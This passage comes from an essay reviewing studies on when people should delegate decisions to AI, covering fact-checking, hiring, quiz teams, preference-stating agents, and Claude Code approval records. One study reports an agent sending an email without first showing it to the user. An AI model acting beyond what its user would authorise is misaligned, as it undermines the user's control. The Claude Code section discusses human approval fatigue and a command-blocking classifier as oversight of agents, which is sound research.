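For the first stage, in July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people online, chosen to resemble the adult population of the United States. Each person judged 30 claims from a public database of statements based on Wikipedia, about 65 percent of them true. For each claim, participants saw a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the claim was true. GPT-4o was then one of OpenAI's leading models, and it had no internet access in the experiment. Participants used a slider to report how likely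 the claim was to be true, and anything above 50 percent counted as "true". They earned 35 cents for a correct classification, and accurate probabilities also raised their chance of winning 20 dollars.

Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, and the AI alone 73.3 percent. The averages were close because participants did better than the AI when its estimates were uncertain, with probabilities between about 33 and 69 percent, and worse in the other cases.

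Agarwal and colleagues used these results to choose five policies. They registered the policies, then tested them on 2,000 new people in September 2024. Each person judged eight claims under each policy, with the policies in random order.

| Who decides | What people see about the claims they decide | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if its probability is below 33% or above 69%, people otherwise | The AI's probability for each claim | 75.1% | 74.9% |
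| AI if its probability is below about 40% or above 68%, people otherwise | Only that 57% of these claims are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The AI's probability for each claim | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Only that 65% of all claims are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, and they ranked the policies correctly except for two that practically tied. Two of the errors are hard to attribute to chance. People who decided every claim with the AI's exact probability did 1.2 points worse than in the first stage, perhaps because they had more claims to judge and worked faster. People who saw none of the AI's individual predictions did 1.6 points better than expected, probably because the claims that the AI is sure about tend to be easy for people too. The method therefore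 overstated how much the AI's advice helps people who decide every claim, predicting a gain of 6.2 points when the actual gain was 3.5.

The best policy, which automated the cases where the AI was confident, got 749 out of 1,000 claims right, compared with 733 when the AI decided everything and 723 when people saw the same predictions and decided everything. So people improved on the AI's accuracy when they decided only the claims that suited them. They also spent an average of 20 seconds per claim, counting automated claims as taking no time, compared with 45 when they decided every claim.

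Once the system had decided the claims the AI was confident about, showing people the AI's probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The probability contains little information about these remaining claims, whereas it would have told people a lot about the ones already decided. Someone who learns that a claim has a 57 percent chance of being true, rather than 45, still has to look it up.

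A more elaborate system could ask people for their own estimates and combine them with the AI's by formula. The best formula that Agarwal and colleagues found would have been right 75.3 percent of the time, barely better than the 74.9 percent for the simple division of claims. Tailoring the policy to individuals did not help much either. Careful participants were more accurate than careless ones, but the ranges of claims worth automating were similar enough that a single policy worked nearly as well as separate ones.

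### Too much trust in oneself

Either distrust of the AI or overconfidence could produce the pattern in the first stage. Publishing the AI's record might reduce distrust but would do little about overconfidence.

The participants were overconfident. Claims they rated as certainly false were true 29 percent of the time, and claims they rated as certainly true were false 16 percent of the time. To find out whether participants also undervalued the AI, Agarwal and colleagues compared the estimates of people who saw its predictions with those of people who didn't, and calculated how much weight people gave to the predictions and to their own judgment.

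Such weights can change an answer. Suppose true and false claims are equally common. The AI gives a claim an 80 percent chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1 in favour, while a person's own search suggests odds of 2.5 to 1 against. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she should divide 4 by 2.5, which gives odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour, or a 62 percent chance.

In a simple version of the model, people act as if they had raised each set of odds to a power, where a power of 1 is the correct weight. The fact-checkers' powers were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for themselves. With these weights, the AI's odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is true shrink to about 3 to 1, and the person's own odds of 2.5 to 1 that it is false grow to about 4.3 to 1. The person then thinks the claim has a 41 percent chance of being true and calls it false.

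In the full model, the participants gave the AI's information close to the right weight, and correcting the small remaining error would raise their accuracy by only 0.1 points. Using all their information perfectly would raise it by 2.2 points, of which 1.7 would come from correcting their overconfidence.

Agarwal and Moehring had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier study, with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, of professional radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues report that the radiologists in effect raised the AI's odds to the power 0.26 and their own to the power 0.87. In the example, this turns the AI's 4 to 1 into 1.4 to 1 and the person's own 2.5 to 1 into 2.2 to 1, so a radiologist with the same evidence would arrive at 39 percent. She would give nearly the same wrong answer as the fact-checker, but because she discounts the AI rather than because she overrates her own search,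 as he does.

Agarwal and colleagues hypothesize that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to advice. The studies also differed in their tasks, their AI systems and their methods of estimating the weights, so we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to professional experience.

In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring described another mistake, ignoring the overlap between one's own information and the AI's. If a doctor and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. Moehring suggests training AI systems to concentrate on information that people aren't already using. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but more useful as an adviser. The overlap was small in the fact-checking experiment,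 so it can't explain much of what went wrong there.

The diagnosis of overconfidence depends on strong assumptions, including that all participants combine evidence in the same way, and Agarwal and colleagues did not register this analysis in advance. The diagnosis fits the behaviour of the hiring managers who delegated more often after learning their own scores. But the fact-checkers hardly became more accurate, even though they learned the right answer after every claim.

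A designer might try to offset the overconfidence by exaggerating the AI's predictions, for example by reporting 100 percent whenever the real figure is at least 75. If people believed the exaggerated numbers, they would be right 74.7 percent of the time, nearly as often as under the best policy. Once they realized the numbers were exaggerated, their accuracy would fall to 73.3 percent, slightly worse than with the real numbers, because they could no longer tell a 75 percent claim from a near certainty.

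People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40 percent less time on claims it gave a 100 percent chance of being true than on claims it gave a 50 percent chance. This did little damage on average. Their own information became noticeably worse only for claims the AI rated as probably false. For those claims, that information pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

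### Replacing GPT-4o with a better AI

GPT-4o was two years old by the time Agarwal and colleagues revised their paper, so they calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that could search the web. Because V(x) describes people and not the AI, they needed only the new model's probabilities for a sample of 5,000 claims:

| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
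| Accuracy if the AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy under the best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of claims left to people under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Under the best division, people still decide about one claim in seven, but this improves overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Sol's estimates are rarely close to 50 percent, so most of the claims left to people are near the edges of the 33 to 69 percent range, where people are only slightly more reliable than Sol.

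When people have the last word on every claim, they score 1.6 points below the best division with GPT-4o and 3.7 points below it with Sol. They still beat GPT-4o alone, but they do worse than Sol alone. Sol's better advice helps them, but less than it would if they always followed it.

These figures assume that people would react to a probability from Sol exactly as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. They might follow Sol more closely if they knew its record. But the fact-checkers already gave the AI's predictions nearly the right weight, so trusting the AI more might partly offset their main mistake without correcting it.

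Sol is probably also more accurate than its score suggests. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that proportion held for the rest, Sol would have made genuine errors on about 5 percent of the claims.

### The same choice inside organisations

The fact-checkers were amateurs working for small bonuses, whereas employees may know things about their work that an AI doesn't. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025), the evaluators were staff and former fellows of a Ghanaian non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Applicants write six short essays, and those with high enough grades go on to a day of interviews and practice teaching.

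The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three procedures. In one, evaluators graded the essays on their own. In another, they gave a first grade, saw GPT-4's recommended grade, and then gave a final grade. In the third, only GPT-4's grades counted. Different staff ran the interview day and did not know which procedure had selected each applicant.

The share of applicants who were eventually hired was about 11 percentage points, or 73 percent, higher with GPT-4 alone than with evaluators alone. Giving evaluators GPT-4's recommendations did not significantly improve results and slightly increased the time they spent. Evaluators overrode the recommendation more than 80 percent of the time when their first grade differed from GPT-4's.

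Some of the gain from automation may come from more generous grading rather than better judgement. GPT-4 gave higher grades on average than the evaluators did, and the pass mark was fixed, so this would send more people to interview and probably find more who could be hired. That was still useful to an organisation that leaves places unfilled when it can't find enough good candidates, but it would be less useful to an employer with too many good applicants and too few interviewers.

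The evaluators had a reason to distrust the AI's grading of essays written by language models. About 60 percent of applicants had used a language model to write at least one essay. As evaluators read more applications, they got better at spotting these essays and graded them less generously, although the grading criteria didn't tell them to. GPT-4 followed the criteria and didn't mark the essays down. Evaluators were about 25 percent less likely to follow its recommendations on them. In a later summary of the study, Awuah and the other researchers explain that evaluators thought the AI couldn't tell which signs of a good teacher were real. This resembles the radiologists' distrust more than the fact-checkers' overconfidence.

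Overriding an AI is sometimes the right choice. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people evaluating loans corrected bad recommendations. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides improve accuracy on average only if more than half of the overturned recommendations are wrong. If an AI is right about 85 loans in 100, and a loan officer reverses 10 of its recommendations, 6 of them wrongly, the number of correct decisions falls to 83. She may still remember the 4 bad recommendations she corrected better than the 6 good ones she reversed.

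The recruiters who left more of the work to a better AI, in the experiment by Dell'Acqua, failed this test too. The 181 recruiters each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The profiles came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters learned how accurate their AI was before they began. These are the results after a practice period:

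| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds spent per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The 1-point advantage of recruiters with the weaker AI could easily be due to chance. The advantage was borderline on a second measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence in each answer. Collins (2024), reviewing the experiment in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would hold up in a repeat of the study, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. Collins also points out that the instructions praised the two systems in different words, so we can't be sure that the accuracy figures themselves changed anyone's behaviour.

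The finding about effort is stronger. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the paper's phrase "falling asleep" doesn't quite fit. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder than usual.

Both groups would have done much better by following the better AI. For every 100 applications, recruiters with the better AI changed about 11 more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Those with the perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99 percent of the time, but still rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay attention.

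Explaining an AI to its users can help them find its mistakes, but it can also give overconfident users more reasons to disagree with it. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-Making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a fashion company who decided how many products to send to each shop. The employees used two algorithms of similar quality and overrode the one they could understand more often than the one they couldn't, with worse results. Those who could follow the algorithm's reasoning apparently overestimated their ability to correct it.

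### What an accuracy score leaves out

These experiments score decisions by their results, regardless of whether a person made them. Many people would object to that. Agarwal and colleagues included policies without automation because society may prefer people to make the final decision, possibly even in fact-checking. The claims in their experiment were politically neutral, and the answers were already in a database. When a platform labels a politician's claim about immigration false, people may disagree about the facts and about what should count as false, and nobody can score the label until they settle the second question.

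Some arguments for leaving decisions to humans are based on AI's current faults. In Education Week (2026), Kathryn Cernera, who leads the teachers' union in Ithaca, New York, calls AI an early technology with problems that make human decisions necessary. Kyra Wilson, a researcher at the University of Washington, expects AI hiring tools to reproduce the biases that people already have. These concerns are good reasons to test a system before using it, but they become weaker arguments for human decisions if the system improves, and giving a biased employee the last word doesn't remove the bias.

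Accountability is a different reason to give a person the last word, and it applies even if the AI is accurate. A rejected teacher can ask an employee to explain the decision, argue with the explanation and complain to the employee's manager. She may reasonably want this even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. But if the employee approves whatever the AI recommends without considering the case, she gains only a name to complain to. He makes the decisions less accurate if he considers every case but trusts himself too much. Having the fact-checkers decide every claim led to 26 more errors per 1,000 claims than the best division of claims between them and the AI. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the predicted difference is 37.

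An organisation could get part of the benefit with fewer extra errors by letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about and giving anyone affected the right to have a person decide again. If people appealed against 5 percent of decisions, and those cases were typical, the predicted number of extra errors with Sol would fall from 37 per 1,000 to about 2. The number might be even lower, since people are more likely to appeal when the decision is wrong. However, this protects only people who know they have been harmed, such as rejected applicants. Readers misled by a system that labels a false claim true have no reason to complain.

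## People who instruct language models to act for them

The fact-checkers only wanted to know whether a claim was true, so they didn't have to explain their preferences to the AI. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight has to say what makes a flight good. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. The agent has no wishes of its own, unlike the insurance adjuster, but it is still a biased delegate if her instructions keep leaving out something she cares about.

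### Describing preferences or showing them

Ellis and Huang tested whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by showing an AI their past choices. The 267 participants each chose between two lotteries 13 times. With those choices still on screen, they then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Later they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare them with the AI's. Each participant's bonus depended on one lottery, drawn at random from those that the participant or an AI had chosen, so participants had good reason to write clear instructions.

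The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's 13 earlier choices and another copy her written instructions. They then counted how many of her new choices each copy predicted, and repeated the test with other kinds of information:

| What the AI knew about the participant | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
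| A description that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The AI could predict 65 percent of choices without knowing anything about the participant, partly because some lotteries were plainly better than others. Her instructions added 6 percentage points, and her past choices added 9. The 3-point difference is less than half a choice in 13, but it is half of what the instructions added. Two past choices did as well as the instructions if they came from the harder pairs, where people differ more. The AI seems to have made good use of the 13 choices, since a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same choices, did only slightly better, at 75 percent.

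Claude's descriptions of the choices did about as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey almost as much as choices. But participants left a lot out, writing instructions that averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Vague instructions suited people who wanted a machine to lie about die rolls for them, but they hinder someone who wants an agent to choose as she would. She might do better by letting a model draft the instructions from her past choices and then correcting the draft. Ellis and Huang didn't test this, and how well it worked would depend on the model, because GPT-5.4's descriptions did no better than people's own.

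Some preferences are also harder to put into words. Suppose someone chooses between a certain 30 dollars and an 80 percent chance of 40 dollars. She then chooses between a 25 percent chance of 30 dollars and a 20 percent chance of 40, so both chances are a quarter of what they were. Someone who maximises expected utility would pick the same prize both times, but many people take the certain 30 dollars in the first choice and try for the 40 in the second. (The amounts are invented, but participants faced pairs of this form.) Such a person might write "I like to play it safe", which would lead the AI to the wrong option in the second choice.

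Participants who showed no such patterns did about as well with instructions as with choices. Each additional pattern lowered the AI's success by 4.1 points when it had instructions and by 2.6 points when it had choices.

Participants also chose which of the two AIs would act for them. Leaving out ties, only 56 percent picked the one that predicted their choices better, which could easily be the result of guessing. Most picked the AI they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. With only 13 new choices per person, though, many of the small differences between the AIs must have been due to luck, so even people who knew themselves well couldn't have picked the better one every time.

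When the two kinds of information conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions in 67 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49 percent. Two people who give different agents the same information may therefore get different decisions.

### A delegate that copies its principal

Ellis and Huang count an agent's choice as correct when it matches the person's own. This may understate how well the instructions work. Someone who writes "always take the higher average" may want an agent that is more consistent than she is, but the comparison would count the agent as wrong whenever it followed her rule and she later broke it.

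Some evidence suggests that people prefer such an agent. In a study by Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and a co-author, summarised by the Swiss economics institute TWI, people could delegate choices between lotteries to an algorithm. Most were happy to delegate from the start when the algorithm picked the lottery with the highest expected value, or average payoff. Clearly fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to follow the preferences suggested by their earlier choices while avoiding obviously bad options. The difference was not mainly due to dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices.

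People may want a delegate to correct their habits, or may just prefer a rule they can understand. The study described the imitating algorithm as one that "relies on modern decision science", from which participants could learn little about what it would do. They were more likely to stop using this algorithm after a lottery paid nothing, but this wasn't true of the one that maximised expected value. Any lottery can pay nothing, so a zero payout doesn't mean the algorithm made an error. Someone who knows the rule can put a bad result down to luck, but without knowing it she may wonder whether the algorithm's choice was wrong for her preferences.

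Past choices may therefore make an agent more accurate but also make people less willing to use it. Designers could reduce this problem by showing users in plain words what the agent has inferred from their choices.

### One system for many tasks

A person may use the same language model to correct her grammar, plan her holiday and answer questions about her photographs, and it may be much better at one of these tasks than at another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people's opinion of an AI in one task affects what they expect of it in the next.

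The 240 participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a day's travel and answered questions about images. They did the three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each, making 7,200 decisions in all. For each question, they could answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then they saw the right answer and the AI's. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 30 percent of the grammar questions, 60 percent of the travel questions and 90 percent of the image questions.

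Participants also repeatedly rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next question right. Those who ended one task with a rating 10 points higher than other participants started the next task 3 to 4 points higher. For example, someone who finished the grammar questions with a rating of 60 would start the travel task 6 to 8 points above someone who finished with 40.

The AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted people's starting ratings in the next, as long as the analysis left out their own earlier ratings. People who are optimistic about AI might give high ratings in every task, but that can't easily explain this result, because the order of the tasks was random.

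Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over irrational because the tasks are unrelated, but that seems too strict. Participants believed they were using one system and didn't know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task. Someone who has seen a system fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans until she has seen a few.

People should revise their opinion of an AI as evidence comes in, but participants did this too slowly. Before each task, they said how they would change their rating if the AI's next answer was right or wrong. Biswas and colleagues used these replies to work out how firmly each person held her opinion and how far she should move. Suppose someone rates the AI at 70, and holds that opinion as firmly as if she had seen it get 7 questions out of 10 right. After one wrong answer, the record would be 7 out of 11, so she should lower her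 rating to about 64. Participants moved roughly half as far as they should have, so she would lower it only to 67. They may have exaggerated beforehand how strongly they would react, which would make them look more stubborn than they were. Either way, they didn't overreact to errors, unlike many of the forecasters who watched a statistical model.

Participants delegated more when they rated the AI higher and less when they were more confident in themselves. The paper's estimates imply that someone with an even chance of delegating would delegate about 55 percent of the time if she rated the AI 10 points higher, and about 46 percent of the time if her confidence in herself rose by 10 points. These shifts are much smaller than they would be if people simply delegated whenever they rated the AI above themselves. Biswas and colleagues call beliefs about the AI the stronger influence, but the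 difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

An earlier experiment by Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, gives better evidence that people make a mistake when they carry over their opinion of an AI from one task to another. The 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two invented crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. They got a useful hint for one crop, which was to concentrate on the wind, and the other crop was harder. Before deciding what to delegate, they saw 30 rounds of the AI's predictions for *each* crop, so they did not need to judge its work on one crop by its work on the other.

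The AI made the best possible predictions for the easy crop, with an average error of about 3 units or less, compared with 8 or 9 for the participants. Participants delegated 46 percent of their easy predictions when the AI was also good at the hard crop, and 35 percent when it was bad at it. In a version where chance events were rarer but larger, the shares were 52 and 41 percent. In that version, participants who had seen the AI do badly on the hard crop didn't think it was significantly less accurate on the easy one, but they delegated less and considered the system as a whole less reliable and trustworthy.

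In some conditions the effect reversed, and people became more willing to delegate the hard crop when the AI was bad at the easy one. Perhaps the contrast suggested that the farmer should take the easy crop and the AI the hard one. A company that adds a weak feature to a good AI system may still put people off its strong features, especially for tasks they feel able to do themselves.

### Delegating unseen and accepting an answer

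The participants in these two experiments had to delegate before they saw the AI's answer to the question, so they could rely only on its record. Someone who sees the answer first can also judge whether that answer looks right, which may help or harm her.

As with the loan officer's overrides, reviewing the AI's answers improves her results only if she corrects more of them than she makes wrong. She needs to know how good the AI is on average to delegate well, but to use its answers well she has to spend time on each one and be able to tell good ones from bad ones.

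Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed the same people making both kinds of decision. They organised 24 quiz matches in which nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, worked with 16 AI agents built by entrants to an open competition. Teams picked two agents before each game, knowing them only by nicknames such as "Magicarp".

In part of each game, the moderator read out clues that gradually became easier, and any human or AI player could interrupt to answer first. A right answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one could lose the team 5 and shut all its players out of the question. Nobody could check an AI's answer before it counted, but a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. After hearing about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team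 immediately asked to mute it.

The team that won the race then got a three-part question to discuss. The players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw an answer from each of their two AIs, with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Muted AIs still made suggestions at this stage, so a team could refuse to delegate to an AI and still take its advice.

Gor and colleagues recorded 387 decisions about muting AIs. Teams were most likely to mute an AI that had recently done badly. They also muted more on subjects where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them play on literature and military history. The researchers estimate that muting helped eight of the nine teams; the exception was a strong team that muted too much. The teams gained 79 percent of what they could have gained by knowing every answer in advance.

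Teams muted the AI at the best possible moment only 9 percent of the time, and too late 73 percent of the time. The late decisions are less serious than they sound, because a team can learn that an unfamiliar AI is unreliable only by letting it answer. Even a sensible team would usually mute it later than someone who knew in advance how it would perform. The 18 percent of decisions that came too early were more serious mistakes, because they came about ten questions too soon on average and left teams no further chance in the race to see whether the muted AI was reliable.

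Teams were much better at using answers they could see. In the 1,440 decisions about the three-part questions, they were right 42.8 percent of the time before they saw the AIs' suggestions and 81.7 percent afterwards. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4 percent of the time. In the published version of the study, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7 percent of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and that wrong suggestions misled them 1.5 percent of the time.

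The fact-checkers who made the final decision got fewer claims right than the AI did alone. The quiz teams had several advantages over them. They were experts, they could compare two AIs, and the question writers had deliberately mixed things that people find hard with things that AIs find hard. A quiz answer is also often easier to recognise than to remember, so a player who couldn't name a composer may be sure of the name once she sees it. A correct verdict on an obscure claim isn't as easy to recognise.

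Teams did worst when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other AI was right, failing to adopt the right answer 60.7 percent of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But a team in this position has one AI agreeing with it and one disagreeing, so its answer has majority support, and agreement is usually good evidence. When teams changed their answer because both AIs agreed, the new answer was always right. Whether sticking with the majority was a mistake depends on how often the majority was right when the team and one AI disagreed with the other AI.

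The AIs' confidence scores were almost useless for settling disagreements. Teams that relied on them were right 52.3 percent of the time. Players tended to favour explanations that quoted the question, though coherence and an understanding of the question were better signs that the answer was right. When their two AIs disagreed, teams learned to pick the right one more often, going from 27 percent of the time at first to 75 percent by the end.

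### Acting without asking

An agent that acts on its own may leave the user no answer to reject. For Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students at one American university did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files, run commands and send messages. They gave these average ratings on scales from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wish that it would ask before acting |
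|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students complained that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, which means being unhappy that an agent did something the user wouldn't have authorised, even if the agent did it well.

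It is less clear that the agent exceeded its permission. The task was to write and send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. That student had left out an instruction, like the traveller who forgot to mention layovers. People may discover what they should have told an agent only when they see what it does. A fixed limit, such as letting the agent draft emails but not send them, would protect users who don't think of the instruction in time.

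Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students cared more about whether an action was irreversible and visible to others than about how much was at stake. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but students were happy for the agent to do it without asking. The agent only told them which file to submit, and they could check the file before acting. Students also thought the agent did worst on the email, which could explain some of the loss of trust. The researchers acknowledge that five tasks can't separate these explanations, and 20 students of the same subject are too few to show how common such regret is.

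The results are consistent with the finding that opinions carry over between tasks, since trust was nearly the same in the four tasks without an email. People may form one general opinion of an agent's ability but hold separate views about what it should be allowed to do without asking.

Sharing the user's values may not be enough to win this permission. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who values caring for others above achievement, the advisers argued as follows:

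- The adviser that shared both her conclusion and her reasons told her to go, because being there shows that she cares.
- The adviser that shared only her conclusion told her to go, because it would strengthen her reputation.
- The adviser that shared only her reasons told her to stay at home, because she can't keep up a friendship if she overextends herself.

When participants said which adviser they would ask about a similar dilemma, they chose the one that shared their reasons but not their conclusion 40 percent of the time, the one that shared both 31 percent, and the one that shared only their conclusion 29 percent. Perhaps they wanted to hear a case for the other side based on reasons they accepted, since someone who already leans toward going to the party learns little from an adviser that agrees with her.

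However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's "conclusion" from the questionnaire instead of asking what she would do. Someone who puts her friends first may still think she should stay at home and prepare. In that case, the adviser meant to share only her reasons would also have shared her conclusion. Some of its popularity may come from participants simply agreeing with its advice.

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants. They refused to consult any of the advisers in 12 percent of cases, and refused to let any of them act in 38 percent. The tasks were the same for both questions, so the difference must come from what the AI would be doing. In a separate set of situations, where an adviser would draft a message for the participant to review, they refused all three advisers 27 percent of the time.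 Participants who would let an adviser act no longer preferred the one that shared only their reasons. They chose almost equally among the three, so sharing their values made little difference to which one they would authorise. The tasks were imaginary, though, and participants hadn't seen how the advisers would handle them.

### What usage records reveal about trust

Developers can see how people supervise agents in real work. Anthropic has published figures on this for Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could turn these requests off.

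Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among those with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often: the rate rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

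These two trends are consistent, because a user who approves every step can stop the agent by saying no and rarely needs to interrupt it, while one who lets it run has to step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to letting the agent act while keeping the right to override it, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean that they trust it less.

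The agent's longest stretches of work without a pause, the top 0.1 percent, grew from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving the agent more freedom for reasons other than new abilities. Anthropic concludes that users allow its models less independence than the models can handle. It compares its records with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that a model could do tasks that take a person about five hours. But METR's estimate is for tasks that a model completes only half the time, so users who check on an agent well before it finishes such a task may just be allowing for the chance that it will fail.

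Anthropic describes experienced users' move away from approving each action as a steady build-up of trust, but notes that some of them may only have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, while those who doubted it stopped using it. Ruling this out would require following the same people over time. Even then, the records wouldn't show why someone stopped approving each action. They may trust the agent, run it on a machine where it can't do any damage, or plan to check all the code at the end.

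Approval rates are even harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 percent of requests for permission. The company suspects that many approve out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a user who approves 97 percent of 1,000 commands still refuses 30. If 2 of the 1,000 are dangerous, her approval rate is the same whether those 30 include both or neither.

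A test with known dangers is more informative. Anthropic reports that human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while an automatic classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and unsafe, blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests, which is much better evidence of fatigue than the 97 percent figure. People might be more careful with their own files than in a test, or less careful because real dangers are rarer. The comparison between testers and the classifier also depends on how many harmless commands the classifier blocks.

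Users approve plans less readily, rejecting 39 percent of those the agent proposes before it starts work. A plan lets a user see whether the agent has understood what she wants, and she reads one plan instead of hundreds of separate commands. An agent that asks for approval less often, and only for decisions that matter, may therefore give people more control in practice.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default reviewer for most subscribers in August 2026. The company has an interest in this change because it lets the agent work longer without a person. It also says that teams using the automatic mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, but those teams chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway. Records from after the change will be harder to interpret, because someone who lets the agent work without approving each action may never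 have opened the settings, whereas before August she had usually decided to do so.
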